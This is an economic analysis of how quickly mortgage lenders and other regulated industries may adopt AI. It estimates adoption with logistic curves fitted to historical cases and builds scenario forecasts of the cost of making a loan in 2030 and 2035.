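More shopping would also lower pull-through, the share of applications that become closed loans. If independents' pull-through fell to the 55% that depositories report, their fulfilment cost per closed loan would rise by about $620, cancelling most of the $786. The increase would be about half as large if AI had already halved the work on each application. Borrowers could still pay less, because better comparison could lower prices by more than the extra applications raise costs.

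Lenders are also using AI to reach borrowers before they compare offers, as Rocket does with its automated contacts. A homeowner who gets a convenient offer from a familiar company on the day rates fall may never ask another lender for a price.

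## How fast do new technologies spread in regulated industries?

Borrowers gain more from AI once most lenders have it, and the industry's average cost can't fall much before then. Automated underwriting, electronic health records and electronic mortgage notes all spread through regulated industries, but at very different speeds.

### Corn, coal and countries

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers adopted a new kind of seed. Hybrid corn gave bigger harvests, but farmers had to buy fresh seed every year instead of saving their own. In most states, the share of corn land planted with hybrids followed an S-shaped curve. In Iowa, the share rose from 10% to 90% in about four years. Alabama started roughly a decade later, took about twice as long, and levelled off at a lower share.

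Griliches attributed most of these differences to profit. Seed companies developed hybrids for the largest markets first, so they reached Alabama later. Farmers then switched faster where the extra harvest was worth more.

Edwin Mansfield's *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) followed 12 inventions in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. On average, it took about eight years for half of the major firms to adopt an invention, but the time ranged from under one year to 15. Firms copied each other faster when the invention was more profitable and when it cost less relative to their size.

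In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) measured how long after invention technologies first reached a country. The lag averaged 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries, and it was shorter for newer technologies. Generative AI has largely skipped this delay, because American lenders could use chatbots almost as soon as companies released them, but lenders still have to fit the software into their work.

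### The logistic curve

The usual equation for S-shaped diffusion is the logistic curve:

share adopted in year *t* = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*g*(*t* − *m*)))

*K* is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The midpoint *m* is the year when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and *g* is the growth rate. The constant e is about 2.718.

The logistic curve describes a technology that spreads as people copy each other. Each year, adoption grows by roughly *g* times the share who have already adopted, times the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. If the ceiling is 100% and *g* is 0.5, growth is about 4.5 percentage points a year at 10% adoption, 12.5 points at 50%, and 4.5 points at 90%.

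The odds of adoption are the share who have adopted divided by the share who eventually will but haven't yet. On a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by *g* every year. When adoption is 10% of the ceiling, the odds are 1 to 9 and their logarithm is −2.197. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the logarithm is 2.197. The difference is 4.39, so:

years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling = 4.39 ÷ *g*

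With *g* at 0.5, adoption takes 8.8 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Two adoption figures are enough to estimate *g*, which is the change in the logarithm of the odds divided by the number of years between the two dates. The estimate depends on the ceiling, which nobody knows until adoption stops growing.

### Automated underwriting

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released their automated underwriting systems in 1995. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used the two companies' annual reports to collect the share of each company's loan purchases that lenders had run through that company's system. The table compares Fannie Mae's figures with two logistic curves that both pass through the 1997 and 2000 values.

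| Year | Fannie Mae | Curve with a 65% ceiling | Curve with a 100% ceiling | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 23% | 19% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 42% | 35% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% | 75% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 64% | 87% | 60% |

With a ceiling of 65%, Fannie Mae's growth rate was about 1.2, so its system took 3.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Freddie Mac's growth rate was about 0.83, so its system took 5.3 years.

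Both curves fit the first four years reasonably well, so a forecaster in 2000 could easily have chosen the wrong one and expected 87% by 2002. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made a similar mistake, projecting that lenders would use their systems for 80% to 85% of loans by 1999. They fell short partly because both companies agreed to buy loans that some large lenders had underwritten with other software. Automated underwriting therefore spread further than the table shows.

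The refinancing boom of 1998 sped up adoption, because lenders needed to handle more applications without hiring many more underwriters. It also helped that the two companies bought loans themselves, since at first lenders using a rival's software had no assurance that the two companies would accept a loan.

Cost at first discouraged lenders from adopting automated underwriting. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 per loan in November 1995, though lenders surveyed later in the decade reported much lower fees. The systems also connected poorly with lenders' other software. Some lenders may have waited because choosing a system tied them more closely to one buyer of their loans.

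### Electronic health records

Few American hospitals had electronic records in 2008, although the technology was decades old. In February 2009, Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt certified systems and use them for specified tasks. These payments began in 2011 and came to more than $30 billion. From 2015, the Act also cut Medicare payments to those that had not done so.

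*Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (Henry, Pylypchuk and colleagues, 2016) gives the yearly share of hospitals with at least a basic system. A basic system has a set of core functions, such as medication lists and clinical notes, in at least one hospital unit.

| Year | Hospitals with at least a basic system |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.4% |
| 2009 | 12.2% |
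| 2010 | 15.6% |
| 2011 | 27.6% |
| 2012 | 44.4% |
| 2013 | 59.4% |
| 2014 | 75.5% |
| 2015 | 83.8% |

Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the growth rate was 0.29 between 2008 and 2010 and 0.67 between 2010 and 2015. Hospitals would take 15 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption at the earlier rate, and less than seven at the later one. If the earlier rate had continued, they would have reached 90% in about 2023, compared with about 2016 at the later rate.

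Three years of data is limited evidence of what would have happened without the subsidies, but a comparison group supports the conclusion that they sped up adoption. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compares hospitals that could receive the payments with those that couldn't, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Adoption among eligible hospitals grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, it grew by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 points a year afterwards. The increase in yearly growth was therefore about eight points larger among eligible hospitals.

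Doctors' offices moved more slowly. According to the National Center for Health Statistics, the share using any kind of electronic record rose from 18% in 2001 to 48% in 2009 and 87% in 2015. That implies growth rates of 0.18 before the subsidies and 0.33 after. Mansfield's finding about cost relative to size would predict the delay, because a small practice has to pay for software and training out of a small income.

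### Electronic mortgage notes

A mortgage note is the borrower's signed promise to repay. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 gave electronic signatures the same legal force as ink and specifically allowed electronic notes for loans secured by property. An electronic note, or eNote, is harder to lose than a paper one and quicker to deliver to whoever buys the loan. The standards body MISMO estimates that eNotes save lenders up to $300 per loan, according to *eNotes Hit 15% of MERS Volume; Laggards Risk $300/Loan* (Ahmed and Finkelstein, 2026).

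Twenty-six years after the law passed, eNotes (electronic mortgage notes) had reached only 15% of the volume registered with MERS, the industry's central record of who owns each loan. Estimates of their growth rate depend on when eNotes passed 1%. If that was in 2010, the logistic growth rate is about 0.18 per year, and going from 10% to 90% would take 25 years. If it was in 2019, the rate is 0.41 and the same growth would take 11 years. The later date is more likely, because lenders rarely used eNotes until the late 2010s. The pandemic then made signing in person difficult.

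After 2000, the main obstacle to eNotes (electronic promissory notes) was getting several companies ready to handle them, rather than the law. A lender that wants to use an eNote needs a closing agent who can handle it, a warehouse bank that will lend against it, a buyer that will accept it and a custodian that can store it. If each of the four is ready for half of loans, independently of the others, only about 6% of loans can use an eNote. If each is ready for 80% of loans, about 41% can. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted eNotes early, but Ginnie Mae, the government agency that guarantees securities backed by federally insured loans, began only around 2021.

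Lenders are optimistic about how fast they will adopt eNotes. In a Fannie Mae (2025) survey, 22% were using them and a majority expected to do so within two years. They may be right, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also expected their underwriting systems to spread faster than those systems did.

### What the three cases have in common

This table collects the growth rates. Griliches's figures for corn are included as an unregulated comparison.

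| Technology | Period | Growth rate | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | 1930s | about 1.0 | 4 |
| Hybrid corn, Alabama | 1940s and 1950s | about 0.5 | 9 |
| Automated underwriting, Fannie Mae | 1997–2000 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Automated underwriting, Freddie Mac | 1997–2000 | 0.83 | 5.3 |
| Hospital records before subsidies | 2008–2010 | 0.29 | 15 |
| Hospital records with subsidies | 2010–2015 | 0.67 | 6.6 |
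| Records in doctors' offices before subsidies | 2001–2009 | 0.18 | 24 |
| Records in doctors' offices with subsidies | 2009–2015 | 0.33 | 13 |
| Electronic mortgage notes | to 2026 | 0.18–0.41 | 11–25 |

Regulated industries can adopt technology as fast as Iowa's farmers did. Lenders took up automated underwriting quickly because the companies that bought their loans wanted them to and promised to honour the result. Hospitals adopted technology faster when the government paid them to. Lenders had no comparable push to use electronic mortgage notes for most of the notes' history, and each lender depended on several other companies to use them.

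These are only three cases, and all are technologies that spread widely enough for someone to track them. Including products that regulated industries tried and dropped would make adoption look slower.

Lenders can start using AI that reads documents without waiting for their warehouse banks, as they could with automated underwriting. But they remain liable for most of the software's mistakes, so savings that depend on a buyer dropping a requirement could spread more slowly, as eNotes did.

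### How many firms use AI now

The broadest American figures come from the Census Bureau, which regularly asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About a quarter had, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) also note in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that industries that work mainly with information lead the Census figures. The survey counts a business as a user whether one employee or every employee uses AI, and it counts every business equally, so small firms dominate the average.

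Gallup surveys employees rather than businesses, using a randomly recruited standing panel. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% said they used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026). A regulated industry could look advanced when measured by use at least a few times a year but slow when measured by daily use.

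*Mortgage lenders slow to deploy AI, despite being a priority* (McNamara, 2026) reported in July that more than 80% of lenders were evaluating AI tools, but only 17% were using them in live work rather than testing. The article's summary doesn't give the survey's sponsor or sample, so the 17% deserves less weight than figures with a clear source.

The Mortgage Bankers Association, Boston Consulting Group and AARMR, which represents state mortgage regulators, ran a larger online survey from April to July 2026. *Mortgage industry AI adoption lags financial services sector* (Kingsley, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of respondents were using AI for at least one of 38 listed purposes, and that 80% had fully scaled at least one. The average respondent had about 10 of the 38 in production. All the lenders expected to spend more on AI over the next year.

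The two surveys' results differ partly because of who answered. Respondents to the larger one make about 40% of American mortgages, and a few dozen big lenders could account for that much, since the three largest made 14% in 2025. Its question was also easier to answer yes to, because the 38 purposes include marketing and general corporate work. A lender could count as a user without applying AI to any loan file.

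The share of loans matters for what borrowers pay, but the Mortgage Bankers Association's cost per loan seems to give every company equal weight. The share of lenders is therefore the better guide for forecasting that series, and it is probably much lower than 95%.

The three sponsors concluded that mortgage lenders trail banks and insurers in developing AI. *5 practices helping mortgage companies implement AI* (McNamara, 2026) appears to describe the same survey and adds financial technology firms to those ahead. Boston Consulting Group sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if lenders feel they are behind. The result is still plausible, because banks and insurers are usually larger and can spread the cost of new systems over more business.

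In the same survey, 59% of respondents named regulatory uncertainty as a barrier, the most common answer. Regulators had helped run the survey, which gave respondents a reason to mention a problem regulators could fix. In 2023, lenders told Fannie Mae that their main obstacles were connecting AI to existing systems, its lack of a proven record, and its cost. Lenders made similar complaints about automated underwriting in the 1990s.

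### Are lenders speeding up?

Fannie Mae surveyed mortgage lenders about AI and machine learning in 2018 and 2023. The share that had deployed it fell from 14% to 7%, while the share trying it out rose from 13% to 22%. The combined share rose only from 27% to 29%, and Fannie Mae's *Artificial Intelligence and Mortgage Lending* (2023) describes adoption as generally the same as five years earlier. Deployment may have fallen because some lenders abandoned their tools, and because executives had a stricter standard for what counts as AI after ChatGPT's release.

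Later surveys suggest a sharp rise. ABA Banking Journal (2026) cites the consultancy STRATMOR for the finding that 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. JBizNews' *AI adoption in mortgage servicing is accelerating, BlackWolf says* repeats a consultancy's claim that the share went from 15% in 2023 to 38% in 2025. The year makes a large difference to the growth rate:

| Starting point | End point | Growth rate | Years from 10% to 90% |
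|---|---|---|---|
| 15% using AI, 2023 | 38% using AI, 2024 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 15% using AI, 2023 | 38% using AI, 2025 | 0.62 | 7 |
| 7% deployed, 2023 | 17% in production use, 2026 | 0.33 | 13 |

The last row combines two different surveys, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests that production use is spreading at most about half as fast as AI use in general.

If 17% of lenders had AI in production use in July 2026 and all lenders eventually adopt it, production use would pass 50% in late 2027 at Fannie Mae's growth rate in the late 1990s. It would do so in late 2028 at the rate of subsidised hospitals, and in early 2032 at the rate of hospitals before the subsidies. Late 2028 seems the most reasonable starting point. Lenders have no subsidy, but they can buy AI far more cheaply than a hospital could buy a records system, and the models are improving quickly.

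Adoption can speed up once a tool becomes good enough to rely on. Koren and colleagues offer software as an example. A leading model solved about 2% of the problems on a standard test of fixing real software in 2024, and a later model in the same family solved 74% by early 2026. They also cite an analysis of 170,000 developers, which estimates that AI wrote 29% to 30% of the Python functions from American contributors by the end of 2024, about two and a half years after the first widely used AI coding assistant went on general sale. But programmers can try a tool without having to satisfy an examiner.

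### Having a tool, using it and redesigning the work

A lender's software supplier can give it AI overnight. ICE Mortgage Technology, whose loan servicing platform has more than 100 clients, has built AI agents into it, according to JBizNews. Those clients could all report having AI, whether or not their staff use it. Surveys that ask whether a company has AI mostly measure availability, which spreads faster than use.

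Daily use of a new technology can lag behind its adoption. Among mortgage brokers, who are often small businesses, 55% use AI regularly, about 35% use it daily and 13% don't use it at all, according to National Mortgage News' *Mortgage brokers embrace AI but seek better tools, training*. Over three-quarters use general-purpose generative AI. AD Mortgage's *Technology in the Mortgage Industry* (2026) says the lender recruited its roughly 250 respondents in April through its partner network and professional contacts. Brokers who like technology were probably more willing to answer, so actual use may be lower. Still, a broker can start using a chatbot without anyone's approval, while a lender has to review its contracts and privacy rules first.

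In health care, a technology can be widely available but used much less often. Every large health system in one survey had AI tools for clinical notes, but doctors in a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, used theirs in only about 30% of visits.

The third curve tracks the redesign of work around the tool. In a mortgage company, this could mean having one person handle a file from start to finish, having reviewers check a sample of files instead of all of them, or paying loan officers a smaller commission on each loan. Few companies seem to have got that far. Mortgage Professional America's *US mortgage firms' AI push stalls* reports that only 2.7% of 5,000 knowledge workers surveyed at large companies in the United States, Britain and Canada had worked AI into their routines and seen real productivity gains. The survey's publisher, Section AI, sells AI training, so it has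 a reason to set a high standard for success.

Hospitals went through the same sequence with electronic health records. In 2008, 1.5% had a full system in every unit. By 2014, about a third did, and three-quarters had at least a basic system in at least one unit. Billing was still expensive.

Cost falls mainly on the third curve. The share of loans that become cheaper is:

share of lenders with the tool × share of their loans they use it on × share of those loans that go through a redesigned process

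Suppose 80% of lenders have an AI tool for loan files, use it on half of their loans, and have redesigned the work for a quarter of those loans. Only 10% of all loans become cheaper. If AI halves fulfilment costs on those loans, saving $786 each, the average saving across all loans is $79. Multiplying $786 by the 80% of lenders that have the tool would give $629, which is eight times too high.

The average cost could even rise for a while. In this example, lenders use AI on another 30% of loans without redesigning the work. If those loans take as much labour as before, plus about $435 each for checking, fees and governance, they add $130 to the industry's average cost, for a net increase of about $52 per loan.

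Software development gives some evidence that widespread use of AI doesn't by itself raise output much. When AI was writing nearly a third of Python functions, its adoption was associated with only 3.6% more code contributions per quarter. Programmers may have used the time they saved on other work, though, and later tools do far more.

An industry commentator quoted by American Banker says that automating a task adds capacity to one role, but the rest of the business may have no use for the extra capacity. The commentator recommends cross-training staff so that they can move to where the work is.

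Many lenders don't seem to be planning for smaller teams. In a 2025 trade survey of 123 respondents, reproduced by the Texas Department of Savings and Mortgage Lending, 66% gave lower costs, including labour costs, as a goal of their technology strategy, but only 16% wanted to reduce their need for people. Compliance was the most common goal, at 73%. Lenders could cut the labour cost of each loan by making more loans with the same staff, and 46% wanted more capacity.

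Redesign is also the stage that depends most on other people. A lender can buy a tool in a month, but it needs thousands of checked files to show that sampling is safe, and its loan officers have to accept new pay plans. If Fannie Mae or a state examiner still expects a step, the lender has to keep it. These delays apply even to a lender whose staff already use AI every day.

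## How far will costs fall by 2030 and 2035?

An AI tool makes loans cheaper only at lenders that have redesigned their work around it, and few have. How far costs fall therefore depends on how quickly other lenders do the same and how much each one saves. People who study AI disagree mainly about how quickly lenders will redesign their work.

### Why AI might spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between better AI methods, products built on those methods, and firms' use of the products. Methods can improve very quickly, but firms take much longer to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences.

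The best evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI spreads slowly where errors are dangerous comes from about 50 uses of software that makes decisions by predicting what a person will do, such as commit a crime. Most of these systems still use simple statistical formulas that are decades old, partly because complex models are harder to test. The health records company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

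Another constraint, which Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, is that developers can fix some failures only after they happen in real use, and customers may not want to be the test subjects. This is a serious problem for mortgage lenders, because a mistake about a borrower's income may not surface until the borrower defaults years later.

Newer evidence comes from software, a field with no licences or examiners. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers wrote code faster, but only part of the gain turned into more finished software. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. A mortgage underwriter checking AI-prepared files could easily become a similar bottleneck.

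Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026) highlighted a law firm in the study that went back to its old process after staff objected to the new one. Anthropic has an incentive to publicise successes, so its account of the failures is fairly credible.

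### Why AI might spread quickly

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

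The 13-fold figure is an average. The cost of achieving a given test score falls about 75-fold a year when AI first achieves it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. Both estimates come from tests, so they exclude the retries and human check that a real loan file needs.

Even so, cheaper AI would save a mortgage lender very little. Model fees were only $49 of the roughly $435 in new costs per loan estimated earlier, so if they fell to zero, the lender would save another 0.4% of the cost of making a loan.

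A stronger argument for fast spread is that AI can do much of the integration work itself. In 2023, lenders said a main obstacle was connecting AI to their existing systems, and AI agents are now good at that kind of programming. In May 2026, Google said its agents had built an operating system for $917. Kapoor and Narayanan criticised the claim in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, because Google hadn't released the code and its "single prompt" was thousands of lines long. But they and their co-authors also acknowledged growing evidence that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

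Some people argue that slow diffusion is mostly an excuse for models that aren't good enough yet. Companies hire experienced strangers without rebuilding their systems, so a capable enough AI should fit in just as easily. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on the group's own work, in which none met its standard for an employee. If capability is the main obstacle, adoption could speed up suddenly when a model passes. But software can't get a loan officer's licence the way a new employee can.

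Integration was still difficult in late 2026. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose companies had replaced the model in a live system, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. At $40,000 per replacement, the engineering would cost the average independent lender only about $5.50 per loan. Checking enough files to trust the new model could take much longer than the engineering.

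The two views may suit different kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that coding assistants spread widely among programmers within one to four years. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs three to five more years before widespread use. Mortgage lenders can adopt document-reading tools about as quickly as programmers adopted coding assistants, but they often need an examiner's or loan buyer's consent to remove a check.

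### A forecast for mortgages

The forecast uses one formula:

cost in year *t* = cost today × (1 − adoption in year *t* × saving at an adopting lender)

Today's cost is $11,615, the average for the third quarter of 2026. All amounts are in 2026 dollars, and the projections hold lending at its current volume. Adoption is the share of lenders using AI in live work multiplied by the share of their loans that go through a redesigned process.

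| Assumption | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of live use | 0.29 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| Lenders using AI in live work, 2030 | 40% | 75% | 96% |
| Lenders using AI in live work, 2035 | 74% | 99% | 100% |
| Share of their loans redesigned, 2030 | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Share of their loans redesigned, 2035 | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| Saving at an adopting lender, 2030 | 6% | 11% | 26% |
| Saving at an adopting lender, 2035 | 11% | 16% | 44% |

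The projection starts with live use at 17% in July 2026 and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The 17% is a trade-press figure whose survey sample is unknown. The projection uses three growth rates, taken from the adoption of hospital records before subsidies, hospital records with subsidies, and Fannie Mae's underwriting system in the late 1990s.

Hospitals also offer a guide to how quickly redesign happens. Among hospitals with a basic electronic records system, about 16% had a full one in every unit in 2008, and about 44% did by 2014. The slow scenario uses roughly these two figures. The middle and fast scenarios are judgements, since nobody publishes the share of loans that go through a redesigned process.

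The savings of 6%, 11% and 26% come from the earlier estimates of how much AI could cut the cost of a retail loan. The 16% estimate assumes that AI cuts fulfilment costs by three-quarters and support costs by a quarter. The 44% estimate assumes cuts of 90% in fulfilment, half in support and a third in sales. All these figures are net of the $435 in new costs. They apply only approximately to the average across all channels, because the lender does less of the selling on some loans.

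In the middle scenario for 2035, adoption is 99% × 70% = 69%. Multiplying that by a 16% saving gives an 11% fall in cost, or about $1,290 per loan.

| Scenario | Rough probability | Adoption, 2030 | Cost, 2030 | Adoption, 2035 | Cost, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 35% | 6% | $11,570 (−0.4%) | 33% | $11,190 (−4%) |
| Middle | 45% | 23% | $11,330 (−2.5%) | 69% | $10,330 (−11%) |
| Fast | 20% | 58% | $9,880 (−15%) | 90% | $7,020 (−40%) |

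The probabilities are judgements too. Lenders' record over the past thirty years favours the slow scenario, but current models can do far more of the work than earlier software could. The fast scenario would require most lenders to restructure loan officers' pay within four years, and loan buyers to accept much less human checking over the same period. That looks unlikely, but the models are improving too quickly to rule it out.

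Weighting the scenarios by these probabilities gives an average cost of about $11,120 in 2030 and $9,970 in 2035, falls of 4% and 14%. The fast scenario accounts for more than half of the expected saving in both years, although it is the least likely of the three.

Lenders' reported cost per loan could easily be higher in 2030 than it is now. The Mortgage Bankers Association found that production costs grew by close to $800 per loan in the first quarter of 2026, nearly three times what AI saves by 2030 in the middle scenario. The trade group also expects lending to fall 5% in 2027, according to Mortgage News Daily's *AI Document, Broker, U/W, QC Tools; Lender/Investor Earnings; Credit News*. If half of lenders' costs are fixed, that decline would add about $300 per loan. Pay that rises faster than prices, as it did between 2008 and 2025, could add another $65 to $130 by 2030.

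The formula also leaves out the cost of using AI without saving labour. If lenders did this on another fifth of loans in 2030, checking and fees would add about $87 to the average cost of a loan, cancelling nearly a third of the saving in the middle scenario.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the middle scenario, in which AI saves $290 per loan in 2030 and $1,290 in 2035. Each row changes one assumption, first to its slow value and then to its fast value.

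| Assumption changed | Saving per loan, 2030 | Saving per loan, 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders using AI in live work | $150–$370 | $960–$1,300 |
| Share of their loans redesigned | $140–$570 | $830–$1,660 |
| Saving at an adopting lender | $160–$680 | $890–$3,540 |

How far costs fall depends most on how much AI saves each lender that adopts it, especially by 2035, when nearly every lender uses AI in the middle scenario. The number of lenders using AI has the least effect, although most surveys measure it.

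The size of the saving depends mainly on whether AI reduces sales costs. If it also cut them by a quarter in the middle scenario, the saving in 2035 would nearly double to about $2,500, and the average loan would cost about $9,120. Lenders could reduce sales costs by paying lower commissions on each loan or by finding customers more cheaply.

Cheaper checking could lead lenders or loan buyers to ask for more of it. If the extra work cancelled a third of the saving before counting the cost of the AI and the people who check it, the 2035 saving would fall from $1,290 to about $760. If it cancelled all of that saving, loans would cost about $300 more than today, because lenders would still be paying those costs.

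### How this compares with published forecasts

No published forecast seems to cover the cost of making a mortgage in 2030 or 2035. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic co-authors, covers the whole American economy. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the study surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was economic growth of 2.5% a year, above the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

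If all the extra growth came from AI, and mortgage lenders gained as much as everyone else, the cost per loan would be 2% to 3% lower by 2030 and 4% to 7% lower by 2035. The middle scenario matches this in 2030 but has a larger drop by 2035, which is plausible because mortgage lending involves more document work than most industries. The economists gave a rapid-progress scenario a 14% chance, but that scenario is about what AI can do. The fast scenario here also requires lenders to change, so the 14% doesn't apply to it directly.

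Economists' estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of the economy's work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 14%. He multiplied the two to get a total gain of about 0.7%. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption could add nearly 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, or about 16% in total. Acemoglu's 4.6% is based on what much older models could do, so it now looks too low. Goldman's estimate depends on widespread adoption, which is disputed.

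AI researchers also expect a long gap between AI being able to do work and AI being used to do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which researchers' median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changes in wording can move such answers by 10 to 15 years, which is too little to explain the 69-year gap.

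Companies' own expectations are closer to the middle scenario. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) found that large firms, including financial and health care companies, expect their AI spending to pay for itself in five to six years. On that timeline, a lender that starts in 2026 would break even in 2031 or 2032.

### Health care, bank compliance and law

AI tools for clinical notes have already reached every large health system in one survey, so access to them does not limit savings. Billing took 14.5% of the revenue from a primary care visit in a study of one academic health system. If AI halved that cost for visits that went through a redesigned process, and 70% of visits did so by 2035, the average cost of a visit would fall by about 5%.

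Patients and insurers would get less of this saving. In the University of California, San Francisco study, doctors with AI scribes billed for about 2% more work than their extra patients explained. Even if providers passed on the whole saving, this extra billing would cancel about two-fifths of it. Insurers' spending to counter the extra billing could cancel more, so total health spending could rise while the cost of handling each visit falls.

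AI could save more in bank compliance, but the risk that the work will grow is also greatest there. In the earlier example, a system that produced 60% fewer money-laundering alerts cut analysts' hours by 38%. With 70% adoption, hours would fall by about 27% by 2035. If the system also found twice as many suspicious cases, hours wouldn't fall at all. Customers would barely notice either way, since the 11 banks that Congress's auditor reviewed spent at most 2.4% of their operating expenses on this work.

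Costs could fall faster in law than in mortgages, because no examiner routinely inspects lawyers' files and most of the cost is skilled time. If drafting and research take half of a firm's hours and AI cuts that time by 40%, somewhat more than students achieved with GPT-4, total hours would fall by 20% at an adopting firm and by 14% across the profession at 70% adoption. But a firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when it works faster, so savings should reach clients first on fixed-fee work and in companies' own legal departments.

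### What to watch by 2028

Five published figures or rules would help show which mortgage scenario is happening. The 2028 values follow roughly from the assumptions above, except those in the last two rows, which are looser judgements.

| Figure | Latest | Slow, 2028 | Middle, 2028 | Fast, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders using AI in live work | 17% (July 2026) | 27% | 44% | 69% |
| Loans closed per production employee per month | About 1.9 (2025) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 or more |
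| Independents' retail sales cost | 214 basis points (2025) | Little change | Little change | Below 200 |
| Cost gap between the least and most profitable fifths of lenders | About $2,530 (2025) | Little change | About $3,000 | Above $4,000 |
| Protection from repurchase demands when AI checks a file | Some of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's own tools | No change | Some outside tools for income and assets | Outside tools for most documents |

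The slow and middle scenarios will be hard to tell apart by 2028, because few loans go through a redesigned process by then in either one. The fast scenario should be visible in the staffing figures, provided they come from a year when the average company closes 7,000 to 8,000 loans.

Two developments could be mistaken for savings from AI. The faster staff cuts that Souza reported as likely through early 2027 would raise the number of loans per employee. Loan officers are also moving to brokers. Independent mortgage banks had a net loss of about 100 loan officers in roughly the first eight months of 2026, while brokers and similar channels gained 327, according to the data firm RETR, cited by Mortgage News Daily. That shift removes selling costs from lenders' accounts, but borrowers still pay them.

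Daily use is a better sign of changed habits than the share of people who have tried AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI at work or at home, but only a quarter of those users did so every day.

In health care, the figure to watch is the share of follow-up visits billed at level 4, which was 45.0% in 2023. In bank compliance, it is the number of suspicious activity reports per employee producing them. In law, hourly rates will be misleading unless clients also publish what they spend on each type of case.
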